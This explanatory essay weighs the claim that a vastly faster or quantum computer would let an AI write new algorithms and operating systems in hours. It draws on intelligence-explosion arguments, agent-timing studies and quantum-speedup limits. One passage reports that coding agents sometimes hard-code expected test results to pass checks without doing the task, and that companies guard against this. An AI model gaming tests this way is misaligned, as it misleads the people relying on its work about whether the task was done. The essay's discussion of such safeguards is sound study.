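# Could a much faster computer let an AI design new algorithms and operating systems in hours?

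## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can write software, and the computers they run on keep getting faster. Some people conclude that an AI on a machine thousands or millions of times faster than today's, perhaps a quantum computer, would write its own algorithms, quantum programs and operating systems in hours, where teams of people need years. They expect the new software to make the AI more capable, which would let it write even better software, with no obvious stopping point.

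Parts of this argument go back to the 1950s and 1960s, but they come from different authors, several of whom meant something narrower than the combined argument needs.

### The terms

An algorithm is an exact procedure for solving a type of problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order. Two algorithms can reach the same answer in very different numbers of steps. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting algorithm needs about 20 million. A better algorithm can therefore speed up a task as much as a computer 25,000 times faster would, which is why the prospect of an AI that invents algorithms attracts so much interest.

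An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, is the software that lets many programs share one machine. Its core is the kernel, which controls memory, running programs and devices. All other software depends on the kernel, so a mistake there can crash or expose all of it.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and normally writes them one after another. Computer code is also text, so a language model can write it. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a test suite or a compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run). The agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.

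A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is always one or the other. Describing fifty qubits together can take 2^50 numbers, about a quadrillion, but measuring them yields only fifty ordinary bits. A quantum program is a list of operations on qubits, called gates, followed by a measurement. The programmer tries to arrange the gates so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and the right one is likely to appear. Programmers usually write these programs as ordinary code on an ordinary computer, with a toolkit such as IBM's Qiskit or Google's Cirq.

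### Five premises

At its strongest, the argument begins with how an AI agent spends its time. Nearly everything it does is computation: it produces tokens, compiles code and runs tests. Suppose a project keeps an agent busy for a thousand hours, or about six weeks. On a machine that performs every one of those steps a thousand times faster, the same agent would finish in an hour without having become any cleverer. No employer can do that with a human team. And if the finished software makes the agent itself more capable, the next project starts from a better position. Set out in order, the premises are these:

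1. Computing speed is what limits an AI's design work.
2. A much faster computer, in many versions a quantum one, would remove the limit.
3. AI can already program, so it can write the new software, quantum programs included.
4. New algorithms and operating systems would therefore appear in hours.
5. Better software makes the AI better, so the process feeds itself.

Premise 4 is a conclusion from premises 1 to 3, and it follows only if speed is the AI's only serious limit. An AI that also lacked good ideas, or couldn't tell a good design from a bad one, would produce poor software faster. Premise 5 needs its own support, because an AI might write an operating system in an afternoon without becoming more capable.

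### Who has argued for what

The self-feeding process is among the oldest parts of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. His argument, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

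Speed plays only a small part in this argument. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but he still concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a great many operations at once. His intelligence explosion also starts from a machine that already outthinks people, which a very fast computer alone would not provide.

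Others argue mainly from speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a version of the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, posted a very short version to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, observed that computer power doubles every two years. He then supposed that the researchers are themselves computers, so that power doubles every two *subjective* years, or two years of work as the researchers experience it. Once machines match human researchers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing power would reach infinity after four years.

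Less than two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1996) gave a date in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. He assumed a doubling time of eighteen months, which shortens the time to reach infinity to three years. He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and adding the final three gives approximately 2025. In the same message, he referred readers to his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* for a longer version and described the arguments as "actually totally implausible", because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling. He added that they were also too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. The date has passed without the event, which is evidence against the estimates more than against the mechanism.

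Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology, objected to this mechanism from the start, arguing that getting smarter might become harder so fast that each generation would take longer than the last. Yudkowsky answered that no gain in smartness was necessary, because faster hardware alone would outpace any increase in difficulty. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had still given no argument for the doubling every two subjective years. The second objection matters because the series reaches a finite date only if the research each doubling requires grows more slowly than the researchers' speed. If every doubling took twice the work of the last, each would still take two calendar years, and computing power would keep growing at its old pace. Yudkowsky's calculation also assumes that a doubling requires only thinking, but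 making chips requires factories too, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for them to be built.

Yudkowsky later moved away from the speed argument. He wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling on which his 1996 posts relied. His *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much further an AI improves when it puts more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms back into its own development. Hanson had raised a similar question.

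In the late 1990s two other authors argued that weak hardware had held AI back. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware researchers can get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that matching the brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He based the lower figure on Moravec's work on the retina and the upper one on counts of neurons, synapses and signals. AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had worked with about 10^6 operations a second, which Bostrom compared to the computing power of an insect. If these estimates are right, early AI could not have succeeded, whatever programs people wrote.

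Bostrom also described the feedback loop, in which AIs help to build better AIs, and he came close to the central point of the modern claim when he added that, once a human-level AI exists, hardware of twice the speed would let it think twice as fast without new software. A few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. This again assumes that a human-level AI already exists. Bostrom relied on neuroscience to supply the software for that AI, and he guessed that this would take about fifteen years. He and Moravec were explaining what an AI needs to be capable at all, whereas Premise 1 concerns how quickly a capable AI finishes a design. Yudkowsky's 1996 posts come closer to that premise.

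Quantum computers became part of the argument through Moore's law, as Grabowska and Gunia (2024) explain in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil tied the singularity, a point past which technological change transforms human life in ways nobody can foresee, to the exponential growth of computing power. When chipmakers began to run into the limits of packing more transistors onto a chip, interest turned to quantum machines as a way to keep that growth going. Grabowska and Gunia list several authors who expected quantum computers to contribute to a singularity or an intelligence explosion: Ben Goertzel (2013), Callaghan and colleagues (2017), Zheng and Akhmad (2017), Yampolskiy (2018), Miller (2019), and Baaquie and Kwek (2023). They also trace the link back to Bostrom's 1998 paper, but they overstate it, since Bostrom mentions quantum computing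 as future hardware only in a note about the longer term, and only as a "maybe". Grabowska and Gunia themselves reject the idea that quantum technology alone would produce superintelligence.

*The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role*, a recent post on the industry blog Quantum Zeitgeist, makes the quantum version of the argument. It argues that quantum machines may be necessary to keep progress compounding because qubits can occupy an exponentially large space of states. It then describes a loop in which AI finds better materials for quantum computers, which in turn train more powerful AI. This loop depends on laboratory work and new hardware, so it is slower than one in which an AI rewrites its own code overnight. The post is useful as an example of what enthusiasts believe. Its main answer to the objection that today's quantum computers are noisy and small is that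 people once raised similar objections to classical computers.

Good (1962) considered an early, modest version of the idea that a machine could take over programming, asking whether people would one day program computers in "ordinary typed language". Good's answer was that this would become possible if and only if nearly perfect machine translation did, since both depend on a deep analysis of meaning. Language models have since learned to do both. In April 2025, the trade publication Quantum Computing Report applied the idea to quantum programs. It invited readers to ask ChatGPT for a Qiskit program that finds a hidden string of twenty bits, and predicted that English might become the most widely used language for quantum programming. But it also said that an AI code generator would choose among the algorithms in its training data and fit them to the user's problem, while people would still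 have to discover completely new ones. That judgement is eighteen months old, a long time in this field, but it still carries weight because the article was enthusiastic about the technology.

The nearest source for the promise of results "in hours" is Sandberg (2018), who wrote about the value of speed in general. His examples are weather forecasts and mathematical problems, where faster computing can cut years of calculation to hours. In both cases somebody already knows what to calculate. Sandberg added that the difficulty of the task and the algorithm used limit how much a computation can be sped up. He did not claim that speed would bring similar gains in designing new operating systems.

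None of these authors states all five premises. In 1996, Yudkowsky described a self-reinforcing process and researchers whose speed depends on their hardware, but his process improved chips, and he didn't mention quantum computers. Quantum Zeitgeist includes the quantum computer and the loop, but doesn't mention operating systems or a timescale of hours. People who make the full claim have combined these ideas, and the links between them are where the claim most needs evidence.

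### The obstacle named in 1955

The founders of AI research had already considered and rejected the premise about speed. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that the computers of their day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They also expected that a truly intelligent machine would improve itself.

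Another item in the proposal explains why speed is a poor substitute for knowing what to write. A machine that can test whether an answer is valid can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order, but McCarthy and colleagues called this method inefficient. There are 2^n possible programs of n bits, so a computer a thousand times faster can extend the search in the same time only to programs about ten bits longer, which is little more than a single character of code.

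Bostrom's figures are the best argument against the Dartmouth researchers, who surely underrated hardware. They hoped ten people could make a significant advance in one summer, using machines that were, by Bostrom's estimate, at least a hundred million times less powerful than the brain. Later events support their emphasis on programs, though. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, above his lower estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This shows that a machine can exceed an estimate of the brain's power while the programs are still missing. It doesn't show that hardware is unimportant, because Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach AI researchers.

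AI can now write programs, which gives a defender of the modern claim some reason to say that the obstacle people faced in 1955 has gone. But the Dartmouth group lacked programs that nobody yet knew how to write. The article in Quantum Computing Report makes the same distinction, between applying a known algorithm and finding a new one.

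## Which parts of software work a faster computer speeds up

Some steps in a software project take just as long on any machine, such as a week in which users try out a new version. These steps are missing from Premise 1, under which an AI's design work is one long computation that a machine a thousand times faster would finish in a thousandth of the time. A computer can also be "faster" in three senses, each of which helps with a different part of the work.

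### Serial speed, throughput and cost

Serial speed is how quickly a chain of steps finishes when each step must wait for the one before. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time when many tasks run side by side. A supermarket that goes from one checkout to ten can serve ten times as many customers an hour, but each cashier still takes as long to scan a basket. Halving the price of computing lets a developer buy twice as much of it, but doesn't shorten any single chain of steps.

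The distinction matters for language models because they generate text one token at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the model can't choose the hundredth before the ninety-ninth. For every token, the chip must also fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers learned in training) from memory. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, one user gets at most thirty tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators can spread the model over several chips, but the chips must then exchange results at every token. Operators can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them together, which helps when the predictions are good.

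Once the chip has fetched the parameters, it can work out the next token for many users in little more time than for one. Raising throughput is therefore much easier than raising serial speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) says that ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) deliver the most cost-effective tokens, while special chips from Cerebras suit work that needs very short waits.

Sharing a chip also has limits. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents with freely downloadable models on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs. With up to 15 agents working at once on a set of terminal tasks, each received about 30 tokens a second. With up to 25, each received about 10. Each agent's speed fell by a larger factor than the number of agents rose because the server ran out of memory for the agents' earlier text and had to process it again.

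Parallel agents help when a project divides into pieces. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes a team of 93 subagents that wrote one large program using 15,314 model calls, for $916.92. One agent split the job into milestones, and others planned, wrote, reviewed and attacked the code. However, a reviewer can't start until there is code to review, and nobody can test a file system until the parts it depends on exist. Google also added a recurring check that restarts hung agents, because one blocked process could hold up the whole team.

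### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the gain for the whole. If a fraction p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Take an invented project of 1,000 hours and a machine that does all computing 1,000 times faster:

| Part of the project | Hours today | Hours on the faster machine |
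|---|---|---|
| AI thinking | 400 | 0.4 |
| Builds and tests | 300 | 0.3 |
| Human decisions, user trials and waiting | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 301 |

Here p is 0.7 and s is 1,000, so the project runs 3.3 times as fast. A machine only ten times faster would provide most of that gain, cutting the total to 370 hours, and even an infinitely fast one would still need 300. If the new hardware speeds up only the AI's thinking and not builds and tests, the project still takes about 600 hours.

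For this project to finish in ten hours on the faster machine, the 300 hours of decisions, trials and waiting would have to shrink to about nine. That might be possible if people let the AI make most of the decisions and used simulated users in some of the trials. A new sorting algorithm may need no user trials, since a program can check its output and count its steps. But these savings come from changing how the project works or choosing a different sort of project, not from a faster processor.

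### Where agents spend their time

Each time an agent uses a tool, the model stops writing until the result arrives (*SPORK*, 2026). Several groups have recently measured how the time is split between the model and everything else.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday work. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). While the agents worked on a request, the model was writing for 41.0% of the time and tools were running for 59.8% (the two overlap slightly). Because the tools would still take just as long, a model that wrote instantly would complete these requests only about 1.7 times faster (Amdahl's law).

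That figure is based on total hours, so a few long jobs weigh heavily in it. Tool calls of more than a minute were only 4% of calls but took 85% of the tool time. For the median request, the model wrote for 28.8 seconds and the tools ran for 0.3 seconds. A faster model would therefore greatly speed up the typical small request but do much less for long ones, which are more like building an operating system.

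Other studies give very different figures for the model's share of running time. Yuan and colleagues found that the model took 71–98% of the time on five sets of test tasks, the most favourable result for Premise 1. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts the model's share at only 40–45% on coding tasks, partly because it counts the time taken to start the agent and its isolated workspace. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, compared ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and other non-model parts took more time than the model or about as much. In an agent that carries out machine-learning research, the experiments took 90% of the time.

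The tool share depends as much on the setup as on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs for agents in a text terminal, Yuan and colleagues measured a tool share of at most 17.6%. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 40% on the same benchmark, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 48% for one agent. No single value of p therefore fits all AI software work. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each measured share, assuming only the model becomes faster.

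| Source | Work | Share of time outside the model | Greatest possible gain from an instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Five sets of test tasks | 2–29% | 3.4 to 50 times |
| *TomasuLLM* | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% (tools only) | 2.5 times |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding tasks, with start-up | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' everyday requests | 59.8% (tools only) | 1.7 times |
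| Chang and colleagues | Automated machine-learning research | 90% | 1.1 times |

Much of the time spent outside the model also goes to computing, which a machine that is faster in every respect would shorten. *AgentCgroup* reports that test runs took 73.3% of shell-command time with one model and 44.5% with another, and most tests run faster on a faster processor. But a faster local machine doesn't speed up remote websites. On a web-research benchmark, *SPORK* reports a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more. Some tool calls also wait for people. In the Codex sessions, 18.6% of the measured tool time fell outside the tools' own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that permission requests account for part of it.

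Agents wait much longer for people between requests. Zhu and colleagues attributed 92.3% of the elapsed time in whole sessions to the human user. This overstates the delay, because developers left some sessions open for days and probably did other things meanwhile. Capping each gap at an hour reduces the human share to 64.3%. With that cap, infinitely fast models and tools would shorten the sessions by a factor of less than 1.6. This limit would not apply to an agent that needed no further instructions, so how often people must step in can matter more than chip speed.

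### What very fast models have done so far

Since October 2025, at least two companies have offered coding models that write about a thousand tokens a second, twenty to thirty times the median speeds that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Both companies found that the rest of the system could not keep up with the models.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, served its SWE-1.5 model on Cerebras chips at up to 950 tokens a second. Teo, Jha and colleagues report in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that delays previously too small to notice became the main bottlenecks. The company rewrote the parts of its agent that check code and run commands, which saved up to two seconds per step. One of its engineers said that a small change to a configuration file now took under five seconds, down from about 20 with existing agents. That is at least four times faster, but it's a single account of a very small task.

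OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, which writes over 1,000 tokens a second, compared with about 65 for the company's earlier flagship models. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that users had to wait for the ordinary processors that handled each request before they could benefit from the faster model. OpenAI then kept a connection open between steps and stored the earlier conversation, so its servers no longer had to process the whole history each time. Early users reported improvements of up to 40% in their agents' work. Those improvements came from removing overhead around the model, and Yu and Nathan don't say how much the faster writing itself shortened a task.

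OpenAI said that Spark completes benchmark tasks in a fraction of the time that the full GPT‑5.3‑Codex needs. It estimated these times by adding up the time spent on writing, reading, running tools and network delays. But Spark is a smaller model, and by default it makes minimal edits and runs no tests unless the user asks, so some of the time saved may come from doing less work.

Neither company has published a test of one model on the same tasks at both speeds. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, came closest, although they slowed a model down. They recorded agents using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then replayed the model's outputs with its response times doubled or tripled while the tools ran for real. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software, tripling the response time made tasks take 2.59 times as long when the tools had eight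 processor cores, but only 1.50 times as long when they had two.

Read in reverse, these results mean that a model three times faster speeds up the work about 2.6 times if the tools have enough processing power, but only 1.5 times if they don't. Faster responses made the shortage worse because more agents ran their tools at once and competed for the two cores. The experiment supports a version of Premise 1 in which the whole machine gets faster. It tested only a threefold change on short tasks, so it can't show what a thousandfold change would do to a long project.

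### More attempts and longer reasoning

A faster machine can finish the same work sooner or handle a larger input in the same time. How much larger depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. If the steps grow in proportion to the size, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle an input 1,000 times larger. If they grow with the square of the size, it can handle one about 32 times larger. In the exhaustive search that McCarthy and colleagues called inefficient, each added bit doubles the number of steps, so the machine can handle only about ten more bits.

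A computer that checks a billion candidates a second can try every combination of 46 bits in a day. A computer a thousand times faster can try every combination of 56 bits in the same time, and one a million times faster can do so for 66 bits. Even a tiny program of 100 bytes has 800 bits. Quantum search changes these figures, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of bits.

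AI agents can write programs far longer than that because a language model has learned what working code looks like, so each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. A faster computer allows more attempts in the same time. If each one succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1−q)^k. With q at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and a thousand make success almost certain. With q at one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of only 0.1%. The formula overstates the chance of success because real attempts share the model's weaknesses and so aren't independent.

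Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Large Language Monkeys*, using a smaller version of SWE-bench. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56% at least once. Repetition alone brought it above the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. But 250 times as many attempts solved only about three and a half times as many problems.

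The gain is useful only if an evaluator, a program that automatically scores or checks candidate solutions, can pick the correct attempt out of the 250. In the SWE-bench experiment, the software's own tests served as the evaluator. On problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer or using another model to choose, and both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

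Choosing the most common answer can still help a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the R1-Zero model scored 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition with one answer per problem, and 86.7% when it gave 64 answers per problem and the most common one counted. The most common answer is easy to find in that competition because the answers are whole numbers. It is harder to find among programs, because two correct programs seldom match letter for letter and someone has to run them to see whether they agree.

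A flawed evaluator can cancel out the benefit of more attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the tests wrongly accept one in a hundred of the others. About ten wrong programs then pass for every correct one, and running a million attempts instead of a thousand doesn't change that ratio. Agents also sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the task. Google warns that a language model facing a hard task may write the expected test result directly into the program, and Google gave one agent the sole job of looking for such cheating. At Cognition, human experts try to get around the company's automatic graders before the company uses them to train models. Teo and colleagues say this can reveal many gaps in ordinary tests.

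Extra speed can also allow longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. Yuan and colleagues compared Google's Gemma model with and without this step on a set of data-analysis tasks. The model needed an average of 18.0 rounds of tool use per task with reasoning and 108.8 without it. Without reasoning, it got stuck trying to edit files, and 95.4% of its 2,757 attempts failed. Running that version a thousand times faster would mostly have produced failed edits sooner, while using some of the extra speed for reasoning would have prevented many of them.

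### A mind that only runs faster

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to his idea of a human-level mind that runs much faster, and called it a speed superintelligence. His example is a brain simulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a living brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a living brain, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

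In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A dog can't write down a partial result, check it and build on it, so more time would only give it more of the same thoughts. In the formula for repeated attempts, the dog's q is zero, so increasing k doesn't help.

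The usual reply to Vinge is that Bostrom starts from a human intellect, which can do all those things. People solve harder problems when they have more time, and a capable researcher would surely produce more in a thousand years than in an afternoon. This reply works if the AI already has human-level abilities. For a present-day AI, the answer depends on the task, since a model may be close to Bostrom's researcher at fixing a known type of bug but closer to Vinge's dog at inventing a new kind of algorithm. The boundary between such tasks also shifts as models improve. Google says its Gemini 3.5 Flash model wrote the operating system from a single prompt, and that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro could not.

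Amdahl's law would apply even to a true speed superintelligence whenever it depended on the outside world. If a user took two minutes to reply, the wait would seem like 33 hours to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls this uneven speed-up "asymmetric acceleration". They write that if technology advanced ten times faster while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

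MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect advanced AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, will gain the most. Software is therefore among the best cases for Premise 1, especially where an automatic check can replace a trial with users. Their forecast also assumes AI that can replace human researchers, which requires better judgement as well as faster hardware.

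## Whether a quantum computer would be that faster computer

Premise 2 requires a machine that speeds up everything an agent does, including running the language model, the compiler and the tests. A quantum computer would do nearly all of that more slowly. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one ordinary chip, similar to Nvidia's A100, with a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades. They generously assumed that the quantum computer would have 10,000 error-corrected qubits and take 10 microseconds per operation. Even so, it would perform only 10,500 16-bit arithmetic operations a second, compared with 195 trillion for the ordinary chip.

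A language model that fills 100 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter has 50 billion parameters and needs about 50 billion multiplications to write each token. At 10,500 multiplications a second, that quantum computer would take 55 days to write one token. The ordinary chip can do the same arithmetic in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Quantum operations are slow because qubits are fragile. Engineers build each reliable ("logical") qubit from many physical ones, and a single operation takes many rounds of checking them for errors. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one Toffoli gate, a basic logic operation, takes about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on an American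 research workshop, quantum hardware is unlikely to become faster than ordinary chips at elementary operations. Any advantage must therefore come from needing fewer operations.

### Why superposition doesn't reveal every answer

A quantum program can put n qubits into a combination of all 2^n candidate answers and check the whole combination in one run. The qubits' state then reflects the result for every candidate, which is why people often describe a quantum computer as trying all the answers at once. But a measurement returns only one candidate, chosen at random, along with its result. If one candidate in a million is right, this is no better than a single guess.

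No measurement, however careful, can extract more than n bits from n qubits. Alexander Holevo published this theorem in 1973, and Grabowska and Gunia cite it. The wrong answers have to cancel out before the measurement, and for a large speedup the algorithm's designer has to find some regularity in the problem that makes them cancel.

Factoring has such a regularity. If you divide successive powers of a number by the number to be factored, the remainders eventually repeat, and the length of that cycle usually reveals the factors. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, uses interference among all the remainders to find the cycle length without reading them individually. It needs exponentially fewer steps than the best known classical method. Quantum computers are also well suited to simulating molecules, because qubits follow the same quantum laws as electrons.

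Even within physics, quantum computers have an advantage on only some problems. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), they can efficiently cool a quantum system to a local minimum of energy, a task that is hard for classical computers if a widely believed conjecture is true. Finding the lowest energy of all is probably hard for both. Nobody has found structure in the problem of designing a good operating system that would give quantum computers a similar advantage.

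### Grover's algorithm and the search for a program

Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm works on problems with no regularity. It requires only a way to check whether an answer is right, so it seems to suit an AI looking for a program that passes its tests.

Grover's algorithm gives each candidate an amplitude, whose square is the probability that a measurement will return that candidate. With four candidates, each amplitude starts at ½. The evaluator flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average of the four to ¼. The next operation reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong candidates go from ½ to 0, and the right one goes from −½ to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it after a single check.

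A search through N candidates takes about (π/4)√N rounds. Among a million candidates, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/1,000, which at first grows by about 2/1,000 per round and gets close to 1 after about 785 rounds. An ordinary search would need half a million checks on average.

In the 1990s, Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of √N checks to search N candidates without any structure to guide it. Roughly, each check changes the quantum state only in proportion to the right candidate's amplitude, which is typically about 1/√N, so the effect takes about √N checks to become noticeable. The proof also covers any algorithm a future AI might invent for such a search.

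Grover's algorithm cuts the search for a 100-byte program from 2^800 candidates to about 2^400 rounds, or 10^120. At a billion rounds a second, the search would take about 10^111 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. It hardly helps if many programs would work. If M of the N candidates work, the search takes about √(N/M) rounds, so even a trillion trillion working programs would leave about 2^360 rounds.

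The ordinary computer in the previous section, which checked a billion candidates a second, could search every combination of 46 bits in a day. A quantum computer doing a billion Grover rounds a second could search every combination of 93 bits in that time, which is less than 12 bytes. But Babbush and colleagues estimate that the shortest plausible round takes 17 milliseconds. At that speed, the quantum computer could search about 45 bits in a day, one fewer than the ordinary computer.

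A quantum computer could be far slower than an ordinary chip even if the AI used a language model to make good guesses instead of searching blindly. Amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's algorithm, does reduce the number of guesses. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, it needs on the order of 1/√a attempts, as *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) sets out. With a success rate of one in a million, about 800 attempts would replace a million. But the language model would have to run on the quantum computer, at 55 days per token. If each attempt is a thousand tokens long, the 800 attempts would take more than 100,000 years. An ordinary chip writing thirty tokens a second could make all million attempts, one after another, in about a year.

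### When Grover's algorithm would pay off

Because √N grows more slowly than N, Grover's algorithm must win eventually, however slow the quantum computer is. To find the break-even point, let P ordinary processors share a search of N candidates, with each check taking a time t_c. Trying every candidate takes N·t_c/P. The quantum computer needs (π/4)√N rounds of length t_q. The two times are equal when

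√N = (π/4)·P·t_q/t_c

and the quantum search then takes (π/4)²·P·t_q²/t_c. (An ordinary search finds the answer halfway through on average, which would double the break-even √N.)

Babbush and colleagues assumed a very simple check of 100 Toffoli gates, which gives a t_q of 17 milliseconds. One core of an ordinary processor does the same check in 33 nanoseconds. More recently, *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a logical gate takes 25 rounds of error checking at 1.1 microseconds each. If a Toffoli gate takes that long, t_q falls to 2.75 milliseconds. The table applies the formula to both estimates.

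| Ordinary cores (P) | Break-even time, 170-microsecond gates | Break-even time, 27.5-microsecond gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 63 days | 1.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 171 years | 4.5 years |

Babbush and colleagues leave out the factor π/4, so their figures for the slower gates are a little higher: 2.4 hours, 100 days and 280 years. Because the break-even time depends on the square of t_q, the newer gate time shortens it considerably. A search that beats a thousand cores after 1.6 days might be worth running.

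But hardly any useful check takes only 100 operations, and the break-even time grows in proportion to the length of the check. Running a program through its tests can easily take a billion operations. Even with the faster gates, Grover's algorithm would then need about 45 years to catch up with a single ordinary core. Adding quantum computers is also an inefficient way to speed up the search. Dividing the candidates among a thousand ordinary processors makes the search a thousand times faster, but dividing them among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster, because the number of steps each one needs is proportional to the square root of its share.

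Hoefler and colleagues allowed the quantum computer about two weeks to overtake a single special-purpose chip. They calculated that each check could then contain at most 68 simple logic operations, fewer than one multiplication of 16-bit numbers requires.

Bitcoin mining is a search in which each guess takes a short but real computation to check. Miners look for an input whose scrambled output falls below a target, almost entirely by trial and error. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) calculates what a quantum computer would need to do this with Grover's algorithm within Bitcoin's ten-minute block interval. At the difficulty of January 2025, it would need about 10^23 physical qubits and 10^25 watts, a few percent of the Sun's output. BTQ Technologies funded the work, but it sells protection against quantum attacks, so it had little commercial reason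 to understate this threat.

These results concern quadratic speedups, in which the quantum computer needs the square root of the classical number of steps. Babbush and colleagues also considered a larger speedup for simulated annealing, a common method for hard optimisation problems. Against ordinary computers with a million-fold parallel speedup, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would need 880,000 years to break even. With a quartic speedup, which reduces the number of steps to its fourth root, it would need 4.9 hours. Babbush's team know of only a few quartic speedups and don't expect one for annealing.

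A recent result may add to that short list. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, describe a quantum method for drawing random samples from a model of interacting magnets. They claim a sixth-degree speedup over the best classical method of its type, which would cut the break-even time from about a thousand years to less than a day. But they estimated how the number of steps grows by using systems of only three to ten magnets, and the trend may not hold for larger ones. If it does hold, quantum computers will be useful for more kinds of sampling than people thought. Even then, the method wouldn't give an AI a faster way to write or test ordinary software.

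### Quantum machine learning and ordinary data

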